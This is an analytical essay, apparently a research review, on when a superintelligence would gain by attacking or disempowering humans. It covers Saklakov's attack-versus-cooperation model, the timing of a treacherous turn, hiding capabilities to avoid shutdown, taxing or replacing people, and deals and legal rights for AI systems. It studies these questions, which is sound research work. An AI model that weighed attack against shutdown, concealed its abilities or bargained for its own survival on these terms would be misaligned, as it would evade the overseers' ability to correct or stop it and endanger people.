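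In biology, at least one partnership ended when one side stopped needing the other. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which help supply energy and descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells long ago. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do one of their essential jobs.

People's leverage also depends on whether they could tolerate the effects of withdrawing their help. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on the AI, switching it off would hurt people too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation could keep the legal right and physical means to stop a system but still find stopping it too disruptive. Backup systems and staff who can still work without AI would make a threat to switch it off more believable.

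People would also have to know when their protection was about to end, and an AI might hide this from them. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable system has a reason to appear weaker than it is, whether or not it is misaligned. The system benefits from hiding its abilities if it is unlikely to be caught and has enough to gain by continuing to run.

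Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it still needs. Inspectors could count these people in mines, factories and power stations, where the results would be harder for an AI system to fake than those of a test of its abilities. But the count would show only which jobs machines had already taken over, so it could miss a system that had learned to do the remaining jobs but was still letting people do them.

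## When would a superintelligence gain by attacking humans?

A superintelligence that could manage without people would have little practical reason to keep them alive, but it would not necessarily gain by attacking them. An attack might fail, and even a successful one would do damage that the system would have to repair. Cooperating is risky too, because people who stay in control can switch the system off. Saklakov compares attacking with cooperating in a simple mathematical model.

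### Saklakov's model

The model divides time into steps. The system can keep working under human control or attack. An attack always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can shut the system down. The choice depends on four quantities:

- r is the reward the system earns in each step it runs.
- γ is the discount rate, which is closer to 1 for a more patient system.
- p is the chance in each step that people shut it down for good.
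- C is the one-off cost of attacking, in the same units as the reward.

A system that cooperates earns r in the first step. It has a chance of 1 − p of still running in the second step, when the reward counts for only γ times as much, and so on. Adding up all the steps gives

value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

A system that attacks at once pays C, earns nothing in the first step and collects r in every later one:

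value of attacking = γr / (1 − γ) − C

If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and attacking is worth 99 − C. The system therefore gains by attacking if C is below 48.75. Saklakov does not say how long a step is. If it is a month, the system faces about an 11% chance of shutdown each year and would give up to about four years of output to remove that risk.

The table shows how the highest acceptable cost changes. The first and third rows apply his formula to new values.

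| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Attacking pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | never pays |

Impatience again counts against a takeover, since the system in the last row would not attack even if doing so cost nothing.

In the model, the system's only motive for attacking is to avoid shutdown. Its reward per step is the same before and after a takeover, so if p were zero it would always lose by attacking. Saklakov relies on the power-seeking theorems to claim that most goals give a system this motive. He does not estimate p or C for any real system, so the model shows how the gain from attacking depends on them, but not how likely an attack is.

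### When peace can last

Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the system or shut it down first. He finds that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the system would gain, or lose nothing, by attacking. The authority would expect an attack if it trusted the system, so it would do better to shut the system down. If the system would lose by attacking, peace can be an equilibrium, because neither side gains by moving first. A well-aligned system would lose by attacking because it counts harm to people as an enormous loss.

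Even then, peace is only one possible outcome. The model holds p, the chance of shutdown per step, fixed, but in reality people are more likely to shut down a system they fear. Suppose attacking costs 60 and γ is 0.99. If p is 1%, the system would accept a cost of at most 48.75, so it prefers peace. If fear raises p to 2%, that limit rises to 65.4 and the system prefers to attack. Fear of an attack could therefore cause one, even if neither side's goals change.

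The result also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. Saklakov argues that working out a complex system's incentives could take far more computation than anyone can manage. People might then shut down a system that would never have attacked them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more pessimistic about the default situation, arguing in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that each side's dominant strategy (its best choice whatever the other did) would be to disempower or destroy the other. If so, better information about the other side's intentions would not be enough for peace, and the payoffs would have to change.

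### Why a growing system would usually wait

In Saklakov's model, a system that would gain by attacking should attack at once, because attacks always succeed and p and C stay constant. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if the system could improve its chances by waiting, as a young superintelligence probably could. The following example is not Saklakov's, and its numbers are invented.

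Let an attack succeed with probability q, and let failure mean permanent shutdown. Attacking has no other cost. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, attacking now is worth 99q. Waiting one step earns a reward of 1 in the meantime, but the system might not survive to attack:

value of waiting one step = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − p) × 99 × (q in the next step)

If q is 0.60, attacking now is worth 59.4. Waiting is better if q will exceed about 0.602 in the next step when p is 0.01, or about 0.662 when p is 0.10. A system under little threat should therefore wait even if its chances are improving very slowly, but a system under more threat should wait only if they are improving quickly.

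Now suppose q starts at zero and rises by one percentage point per step. The table shows when the system would do best to attack. The last column allows for the chance that people shut it down before then.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Attacks when its chance of success reaches | Overall chance that it takes control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 17% |
| 5% | 33% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% |
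| 20% | 9% | 1% |

At a 1% risk of shutdown, the system behaves well for 100 steps and attacks only once it is certain to win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a treacherous turn.

If an AI system is going to attack, threatening to shut it down brings the attack forward, and people are better off if it comes while the system is weak. Raising the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step cuts the chance of a takeover from 37% to 3%. But people would probably shut down a harmless system within seven steps too, and lose whatever good it was doing. A failed attack could also kill many people.

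Steady vigilance from the start has a different effect from sudden alarm later. If people posed only a 1% threat until the system's chance of success reached 70%, and then raised the threat to 10%, the system would attack at once and probably win.

### Why people might strike first

People who see a system growing stronger have the opposite problem, because their chances get worse as they wait. Political scientists have studied this situation between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is destructive, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side would have an incentive to break the agreement later and cannot bind itself to keep it.

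Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people and an AI system are dividing the world's resources. A war would destroy 20% of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. People would have an 80% chance of winning today but only a 30% chance from next year on.

If people fight now, they can expect 80% of the 80% of resources left after the war, or 64% of the original total. If they wait, the AI could expect 56% from a war next year and would refuse to settle for less, leaving people with at most 44%. Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 70% for people and 30% for the AI than with a war today, from which the AI can expect only 16%. But the AI would have no reason to honour the split next year, when it could expect 56% from a war, so people who care about the long run would fight now.

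Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let s be the fall in the weakening side's chance of winning and d the share of resources that war destroys. If both sides are patient, the weakening side does better to fight when

s(1 − d) > d

In the example, s is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.4 and people do better by fighting. If their chance of winning fell only from 80% to 60%, the left side would be 0.16 and they would do better by keeping the peace. Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore the most dangerous.

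Fearon argues that the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, though it probably made Germany more willing to risk one.

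The equivalent of a preventive war against an AI system could be simply switching it off. In Mohseni's model, people can halt an AI after a first period of cooperation, and they do so if they expect worse terms in the second period, even if another arrangement would have left both sides better off. A binding promise by the AI would avoid this waste, but the AI might later be clever enough to evade its enforcement.

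An off switch is hard to bargain over because, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation. A limit on self-improvement raises a similar problem, since any improvement people allowed would shift power towards the AI.

A system that expected people to act against it might strike first. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because someone who has been shot can't retaliate. An AI that could disable its off switch in seconds and people who could cut its power without warning would be in much the same position.

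Disagreement about who would win makes a settlement harder still. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect fighting to yield, on average, 56% of the original total (70% of the remaining 80%), and no division could give both sides that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and no human–AI war has happened. People might also be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool.

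There are several reasons to doubt that people would strike first. Fearon finds it implausible that the advantage of surprise alone often causes wars, because states have lived for years with the same weapons without attacking one another. People may also fail to notice the shift in power, especially if the system hides its abilities. A company that earns a lot from a system, or a government that relies on it, may keep hoping that the next version will be safe.

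Michael Mazarr makes a related objection to the view that a government will attack a rival country's AI project before it produces a superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, he argues that progress will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single step would be an obvious moment to attack. He adds that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues, by contrast, that the risk of such an attack is significant.

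This is a good reason to expect governments to hesitate. It is less reassuring about a misaligned system, because many small steps can still add up to a large shift in power that nobody acts on in time. Mazarr also accepts that leaders could attack because they wrongly believed a sudden shift was coming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may well disagree about who is ahead. The threat of a foreign attack on its data centres would add to the AI system's risk of being shut down, even if its developers trusted it completely.

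### Fear of a second superintelligence

Even a system confident of defeating people might kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares raises this motive in *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks killing people would probably be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt, especially if they were trying to avoid detection.

A reader of the post disagreed that keeping watch would be hard, because several superintelligent guards for every living person would use few resources compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. A system could also stop people from building a rival by controlling the chip factories and large data centres, which are much easier to find than eight billion individuals. Soares's argument therefore supports disempowering people more strongly than it supports killing them.

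Early in the transition, though, the system would not have billions of guards, and competing companies might be only months from building a rival. In the waiting example, a 4% chance per step that a rival arrives and destroys the system would work much like an extra chance of shutdown. Added to a 1% threat from people, it would lead the system to attack when its chance of success reached 33%, instead of waiting for certainty. People could therefore provoke an attack by continuing to build better AI, even if they didn't threaten the system themselves.

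### Conflict between AI systems

If several powerful AI systems exist, one of them might attack people to get ahead of the others. Saklakov suggests that a misaligned system could seize resources before its rivals did. He conjectures that peace would require that every advanced system be worse off if it attacked, because a single attacker could draw the rest into a conflict. He does not prove this, and his formal results cover only one AI and one human authority.

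Christiano, replying to Soares, describes how people might die in such a conflict even if no system particularly wanted them dead. Power stations and factories that were not worth taking from people in peacetime could decide a war between two evenly matched rivals. A weak system might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threat if they refused.

Rival systems could also protect people. A system that attacked would risk retaliation from the others, some of which might be helping people or trying to keep any one rival from controlling everything. In the waiting example, this would lower q. But the systems could instead agree to take power together and divide the gains, and then having several of them would not protect people. Which outcome is more likely depends on how well the systems could enforce agreements with one another, which nobody knows yet.

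### Why a system might choose not to attack

The most obvious objection is that war could destroy things the system needs. Suppose it loses no resources in the attack but can do nothing useful afterwards until ruined power stations and chip factories are rebuilt. With Saklakov's main numbers, it would still gain by attacking if the interruption lasted no more than 68 steps, or about five and a half years if a step is a month. A system that could rebuild within a year might therefore accept a very destructive war, but one that still depended on chip specialists in Taiwan might never recover, so it would do better to keep the peace for longer.

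The system could also gain power lawfully. If its work were far more valuable than anyone else's, it could become rich by selling that work, then buy land, factories and political influence. It could also become so useful that nobody would dare to switch it off. It might even try to preserve property rights, because they would protect it from other AI systems.

The longer a system must wait to become secure by lawful means, the weaker its reason to stay peaceful. Suppose it faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step until it becomes secure, and none after that. If security takes 50 steps, the system would prefer an immediate attack only if its chance of success was above 69%. If security takes ten steps, the chance would have to be above 92%. With no lawful route to security, a 51% chance would be enough. People could therefore make an attack less attractive by giving the system a quick and reliable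 way to become secure, but they would give up their power to shut it down.

A lawful rise to power could also end badly for people, since the AI could outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni argues that if people could no longer enforce the law themselves, their rights would depend on whether the AI systems enforcing it cared about them. He accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs, as the separation view predicts a mature system could.

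A sufficiently powerful system might also not bother to attack. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power because weaker systems pose little danger and vastly stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. He compares the stronger systems to people stepping on anthills. Such a system would lose almost nothing in a war, but it might also have nothing to fear from people.

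Another example with invented numbers shows how the incentive to attack could rise and then fall. As before, r is 1, γ is 0.99 and C is zero. The calculation for each stage assumes that conditions will stay the same from then on.

| Stage | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of attacking | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 5% | 5.0 | 16.8 |
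| Middle | 70% | 3% | 69.3 | 25.2 |
| Late | 100% | 0% | 99 | 100 |

A superintelligence could gain security by attacking humans in the middle stage of its development, when it is strong enough to win but still has something to fear. In the early stage it is too weak to attack, and by the late stage an attack would not make it any more secure. If it expected to reach the late stage soon, it might wait, but a sudden threat from people or a rival AI could lead it to attack sooner.

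The late system's restraint depends on the assumption that a takeover brings it only security. If controlling Earth also doubled its reward, attacking would be worth 198 instead of 99, and the system would gain by attacking even though people could no longer harm it.

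## Could trade, agreements or a route into space prevent conflict?

A superintelligence would have less reason to attack if it could get most of what it wanted peacefully. Trade might supply it with resources, legal rights might protect it from shutdown, and industry in space might eventually do both. These arrangements would matter most in the middle of the transition, when an attack by the system could succeed and people could still threaten it.

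### Punishment, escape and taxation

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a misaligned AI would usually do better to leave people with something. He describes four cases in which the AI wants to make paperclips, needs zinc to do so and gives no weight to human welfare.

In the first case, a government can still punish the AI. The AI either buys zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The numbers below are invented, but they follow Thompson's ranking of the outcomes.

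| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | E_a = 5 | E_h = 5 |
| The AI steals it and people do nothing | S_a = 10 | −H_h = −6 |
| The AI steals it and people punish the theft | −P_a = −8 | −C_h = −4 |

People lose 4 by punishing the theft and 6 by ignoring it, so they would punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc, because buying gives it 5 and stealing would give it −8. If people lost 7 by punishing the theft, they would ignore it and the AI would steal. Honest trade therefore requires people's loss from punishing theft (C_h) to be smaller than their loss from ignoring it (H_h). The model leaves out an attack on the government, which would remove the threat of punishment.

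In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals control other areas. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can steal everything now and get little once people have left, or it can skim off a modest amount every year. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s its yearly take after that, and T its yearly take from skimming. The discount factor δ measures its patience, like γ in Saklakov's model. It skims if

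δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 5 and T is 30, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.74, meaning that it values next year's zinc at least 74% as much as this year's.

This case assumes that some rival would take less, that the rivals don't collude, and that the AI wants what people produce. An AI that wanted the farmland instead would lose nothing when people left, because the land would stay.

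In the third case, one AI dominates and people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce much the next year. A patient AI would therefore tax them instead of robbing them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. The AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more.

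Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire for this reason. In Saklakov's model, however, impatience makes a takeover less attractive. If both are right, an impatient system is less likely to seize power but would treat people worse if it gained power.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in future production. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves no zinc to steal, and they produce more only if the AI pays in advance. If ignoring people is worth 6 to the AI and a delivery of zinc is worth 10, it pays in advance as long as it values the delayed delivery at 60% or more of an immediate one. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

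People's threat to stop producing is weaker than the model implies. Billions of them would have to coordinate to withhold their labour. The AI in the model also has no way to threaten those who refuse to work, although slave owners have extracted labour by force without paying for it in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

- people cannot credibly punish the AI;
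- they cannot escape to a rival;
- the AI cares little about the future.

In the third case, people would survive but have no power over their future. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, and that it would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these raised their output.

### When replacing people pays better

The four cases also leave out the option of removing people and running their land with machines. The AI's patience protects people in Thompson's third case, but it can make them less safe once the AI has that option.

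Suppose that replacing people yields nothing in the first year, while the AI clears the land and builds machines, and 40 in every later year. With the numbers used above and a δ of 0.95, the three strategies have these total values:

| Strategy | First year | Each later year | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal everything | 100 | 5 | 195 |
| Tax | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| Replace people | 0 | 40 | 760 |

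The AI robs people if δ is below about 0.74, replaces them if δ is above 0.75, and taxes them only in the narrow range between. If machines could produce less than 30 a year on the same land, the AI would never replace people, however patient it was. So Thompson's third condition should require both that the AI care about the future and that people be worth more to it than whatever could replace them.

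Thompson's argument about trade is based on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein point out that people could keep this advantage as long as chips were scarcer than energy, because people don't need advanced chips to live. The AI could then gain by hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them with, say, the formula for a vaccine.

Early in the transition, robots and chips would probably be scarcer than land, so Thompson's assumption is reasonable. It fails once machines can do the remaining human jobs and energy or land becomes the main limit on growth. By the earlier solar power estimates, growth would start to reach that limit after about six doublings, when panels had filled most of the deserts. The limit would ease only when the AI could get much of its energy from space.

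Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI could overcome the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again. Fusion might help for a while, but waste heat would limit how much fusion power anyone could use on Earth.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But if the AI needed neither their work nor their goods, then however hard they tried, they could offer it little except resources it could probably take anyway.

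### Building industry off Earth

Potapov proposes another way to avoid conflict, in which the AI cooperates with people while it builds its own industry away from Earth. At first it would import precise components and make only the bulky parts locally, then gradually learn to make the rest. He uses Mars as an example because it has carbon dioxide, water ice, a wide range of minerals and plausibly nuclear fuel. Machines would not need it to be habitable. He thinks that, with much better robotics, the project could take from several decades to a century.

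The table shows how the quantities in Saklakov's model would change from one stage to the next. Potapov describes the first and last stages, and the middle row covers the period between them.

| Stage | Chance of shutdown (p) | Cost of attacking (C) | Reward from cooperating (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on Earth | Substantial | High, because the AI would lose suppliers it can't replace | High, because it can use Earth's factories and capital |
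| Makes most things itself | Falling | Lower, because it would lose only a few specialised parts | Lower, for the same reason |
| Independent | Near zero | Low | Depends on what it still wants from people |

Losing Earth's industry could be enough to make cooperation the AI's better choice at the first stage. With Saklakov's main numbers, cooperating is worth 50.25 to the AI and a successful attack is worth 99 before costs. If the attack permanently halved the AI's output, a successful attack would be worth only 49.5, so the AI would do better to cooperate even if it was certain to win.

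Potapov gives no values for these quantities and says that a formal version of his argument would have to add the AI's degree of independence to the model. The earlier calculation about lawful routes to security, which ignored damage from an attack, gives a rough idea of how quickly such a route would need to work. At a 1% chance of shutdown each month, an AI with a five-year route gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 66%. With a twenty-year route the figure is 51%, the same as with no peaceful route at all, because the AI would have only a 9% chance of lasting that long.

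The prospect of leaving Earth would therefore do little to prevent an attack if departure was decades away and people were likely to shut the AI down in the meantime. It could do much more if the AI could leave quickly or if people made shutdown less likely. But people would find it hard to promise that shutdown will stay unlikely, because the growth of the AI's industry would move it out of their control, and that kind of shift in power could lead them to strike first. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to cooperating and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't exploit them.

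The risk of conflict would also depend on whether the AI first stopped needing Earth's factories or first became safe from human attack. If it could replace those factories while its own were still vulnerable to missiles or sabotage, it would have little to lose by attacking people and still have a reason to do so. People would be safer if the AI moved out of their reach while it still needed supplies from Earth.

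Potapov describes nothing that would physically stop the AI from attacking once it was fully independent. He expects its main reasons for attacking to have faded by then, because people could no longer shut it down and Earth would no longer limit its growth. How it treated people after that would depend on its goals. His argument addresses the fear of shutdown fairly well, but it is weaker on other motives for an attack, since Earth's matter would still be useful and people might still build a rival superintelligence.

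### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by law. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and they argue that this leaves both sides with a reason to attack. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | The AI attacks | The AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

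People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Several obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish the AI has little effect if it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would require people to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. A contract not to fight could not be enforced after a successful attack, because there would be no court in which to sue.

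Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because it is small. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

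This total does not include discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a month, the limit would be less than 1% a year. The discount must also cover the risk that trade will end, for example because machines replace the human workers. Rights would therefore work best where trade was frequent and likely to continue.

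Peace is not guaranteed even when trade is worth more than an attack, because each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to. If lasting peace has a payoff of 6,000 for each side, attacking is the better choice for a side that thinks its chance of being attacked is above 50%. If the payoff is 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak. People could exploit weak systems without fear, so choosing to trade with them would signal good faith because it would mean giving up the gains from exploitation.

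There is some evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a mix of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other with machines, so they are weak evidence about what would happen once an AI could replace humans that way.

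Rights could also make a conflict worse by delaying it. An AI might use its contracts and property to grow rich, then attack once it no longer needed or feared people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but think rights would reduce the risk overall. Their conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that conflict would otherwise be nearly certain. In the earlier waiting example, an AI that could safely wait until it was strong was far more likely to take control than one that had to attack early, so a delay helps people only if they use it to become safer.

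Salib and Goldstein therefore propose attaching duties to the rights. AI systems would need human oversight to improve themselves, would have to disclose how they used computing power and could not invest in weapons. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. People could also keep a way to hurt an AI that attacked, such as an imperfect off switch or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Crippling chip production would harm the AI far more than it harmed people, but the system would have to be very hard to disable or to trigger by accident.

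### Deals and believable promises

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests compensating "schemers", AI systems that secretly work against their developers, for helping to prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous successors. An early schemer might accept because it was too weak to take over by itself and had no reason to expect a later system to share its goals. One with a good chance of taking over might demand a large share of control over the future.

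*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives an example of a possible trade. Developers who have withdrawn a system from use could ask it to point out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research, and promise it resources later in return. The developers would get evidence they can check, and the system would get something when it has no better option.

A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* thinks people could secure an AI's cooperation by offering it a tiny share of future resources, if its wants level off so that it values one galaxy almost as much as a billion. An AI that always wanted more would be harder to satisfy.

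Deals with AI might be useful only briefly. If AI improves quickly, developers could go from a system they can control without a deal to one whose cooperation would require more than they can offer, with little time in between. A company also has no authority to promise resources on behalf of its government or future generations.

The system would have good reasons to doubt any offer. Developers control what it sees and remembers, and can train false beliefs into it with tens of thousands of invented documents. An offer could be a test of whether it is misaligned. Even if the offer were real, people could take the payment back, because an AI cannot legally own anything. These doubts would raise the price. A risk-neutral system that would accept a guaranteed $1 million would want $4 million if it saw only a one in four chance of being paid.

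People could make their promises more believable by giving the AI something they could not take back. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours compensation that the AI can verify and use immediately, such as computing time. Legal rights would help with longer agreements, provided courts enforced them against the developer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that developers should sometimes refrain from lying to AI systems so that they can negotiate credibly. Developers would have to adopt this policy before they needed it and keep to it even when a lie would be useful.

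An AI can most easily make its side of a deal believable by delivering something people can check before they give anything in return, such as evidence of past sabotage. People can't check a promise not to seize power later in this way, because a system waiting for its chance would also behave well today. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* adds that it is unclear which entity a deal would bind, or for how long. A long-term promise would be more believable if the AI would lose something valuable by breaking it. It could deposit money as a bond, accept inspections or leave essential supplies in human hands. A superintelligence might eventually find a way around all of these safeguards, so they offer the most protection while it is still weak.

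### Keep it in the human economy or let it go?

mkualquiera, who set out the separation view, thinks the greatest danger comes from forcing a superintelligence to remain part of the human economy. If it could not use resources elsewhere, it would have to compete for those that people need. It might obey the letter of its restrictions while gathering power, then break free and treat its former controllers as enemies. Countries might also race to build controlled superintelligences of their own and neglect safety.

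A system with a safe way out plausibly has less to gain from a fight, as Potapov also argues. But the argument assumes that a separate economy is available. A young superintelligence would depend on human power grids and chip factories, so letting it leave would mean giving it enough equipment to start elsewhere. Until then, restricting it would not be the cause of competition for Earth's resources. The race between countries could also still happen after one superintelligence left.

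The main objection to letting the system leave is that people would lose their remaining means of correcting it. While it depends on Earth, they can inspect it, retrain it or withhold parts. If they discovered a dangerous goal after it had become independent, they could do very little. mkualquiera answers that no containment would hold a superintelligence for ever. Even if that is true, containment that lasted five years would give people that time to study the system and improve their defences.

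Potapov suggests a middle course in which people give the AI critical supplies only if it accepts limits. For example, they could permit a small factory on the Moon, inspect it, and provide the parts for a larger one only if the AI had kept its promises. This would give both sides time to build trust, but people would have less leverage after each step and none after the last.

The case for letting a superintelligence go is therefore weak early on, when people can still learn about it and correct it. The case becomes stronger if people are likely to lose control anyway and trying to keep it would provoke an attack. Even then, mkualquiera's peaceful separation would require people to promise not to build another superintelligence to serve them, since the first might see it as a threat. No single company or government could make that promise for everyone else.

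## Could the transition kill everyone, and how likely is that?

Extinction means the death of every human, so a superintelligence that attacked people or outgrew them could kill a great many without driving humanity extinct. A war that killed seven billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would leave about as many people alive as there were in 1800.

### What extinction requires

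*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the steps by which an AI hazard could lead to extinction through a catastrophe:

1. An AI system, or someone using one, starts something hazardous.
2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. Civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe.
6. The survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need.
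7. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses its future in some other way.

Each step needs its own evidence. For example, studies of power grids and other linked networks show how a local failure can spread, but not that it would kill everyone it reached. The paper gives no probability for the whole chain. It also points out that permanent disempowerment could happen gradually, without any catastrophe.

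Breaking the route into steps can make extinction look less likely than it is. If each of the six steps had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, all six would happen only 1.6% of the time. But all six might depend on one thing, such as whether the system far outclassed the people opposing it. If there were an even chance of that, all six could happen about half the time.

The last steps toward extinction are the hardest. *Extinction of the human species* explains that because people live in almost every environment on Earth, a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. Humanity's efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fall short.

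In 2025 a three-person team at RAND looked for ways an AI could meet these conditions. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that no AI could wipe out a species so numerous, adaptable and widespread, and tried to find a scenario that would refute it.

The team did not find that nuclear war or ordinary global warming would kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. If the planet warmed, people could move towards the poles. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team could not rule out extinction from engineered pandemics if the AI also found a way to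 kill communities that had cut themselves off. They also could not rule it out from the mass production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible. The AI would need all of the following:

- a goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its plans for long enough;
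- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse.

The last of these is close to AI self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI will probably reach self-sufficiency within ten years, while Lee thinks it is more likely to take fifty.

This list fits an AI that attacks while people still run the world. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control for good would be in no hurry. It would already control the physical systems and have little left to hide. It would lack only the goal of causing extinction, and it might not need that goal, because a machine economy could make Earth unlivable as a side effect of growing. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of scenarios built around a deliberate attack, but it doesn't cover extinction from waste heat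 or lost farmland.

### Failed attempts by weaker systems

The first deaths could come before any takeover succeeded. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts deaths from failed takeover attempts and from smaller power grabs along the way. If many different rogue AI systems were active, at least one would be more likely to benefit from mass death.

Failed attacks could easily outnumber successful ones. In the earlier waiting example, a system with a 10% chance of being shut down at each step attacks when its chance of success is only 18%. At those odds, more than four attacks would fail for every one that succeeded.

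A failed attack would probably not cause extinction. A system that still needed people to run its power stations could not outlast them, and the survivors would be on guard against another attack. The attack could still kill an enormous number of people, particularly if the system released a disease that kept spreading after its defeat. Greenblatt notes that safety measures could reduce these deaths even if they did not prevent a takeover in the long run.

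### Killing to win or keep power

A successful takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, depending largely on how strong the AI system was. Greenblatt expects a weaker system to kill a larger share, because it would be less confident of winning while people could still resist. If it won only partial control, it might kill most of the remaining people to avoid losing power later. But a system that still needed human allies would have a reason to kill fewer.

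He guesses that, if industrial growth does not cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone. It makes sense for the second figure to be much lower, because to stay in power a system has to destroy people's ability to organise armies and build rival AI systems, which it can do without killing everyone on every remote island.

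### Growth that destroys the conditions for life

Once a system was secure, the greatest danger would come from its industrial activity. Greenblatt thinks this activity would eventually kill everyone if the system had no reason to keep people alive.

His estimate for this stage starts from the 85% chance that a system would have at least a small motive to spare people. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the system was impatient, was racing against rivals or never got around to acting on it. That leaves people safe from industrial growth in about 70% of cases. He then makes two adjustments:

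- There is perhaps a 30% chance that the system would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people. A motive that large would probably overcome the obstacles, which lowers the 20% to about 15%.
- Some systems might not want to grow quickly at all.

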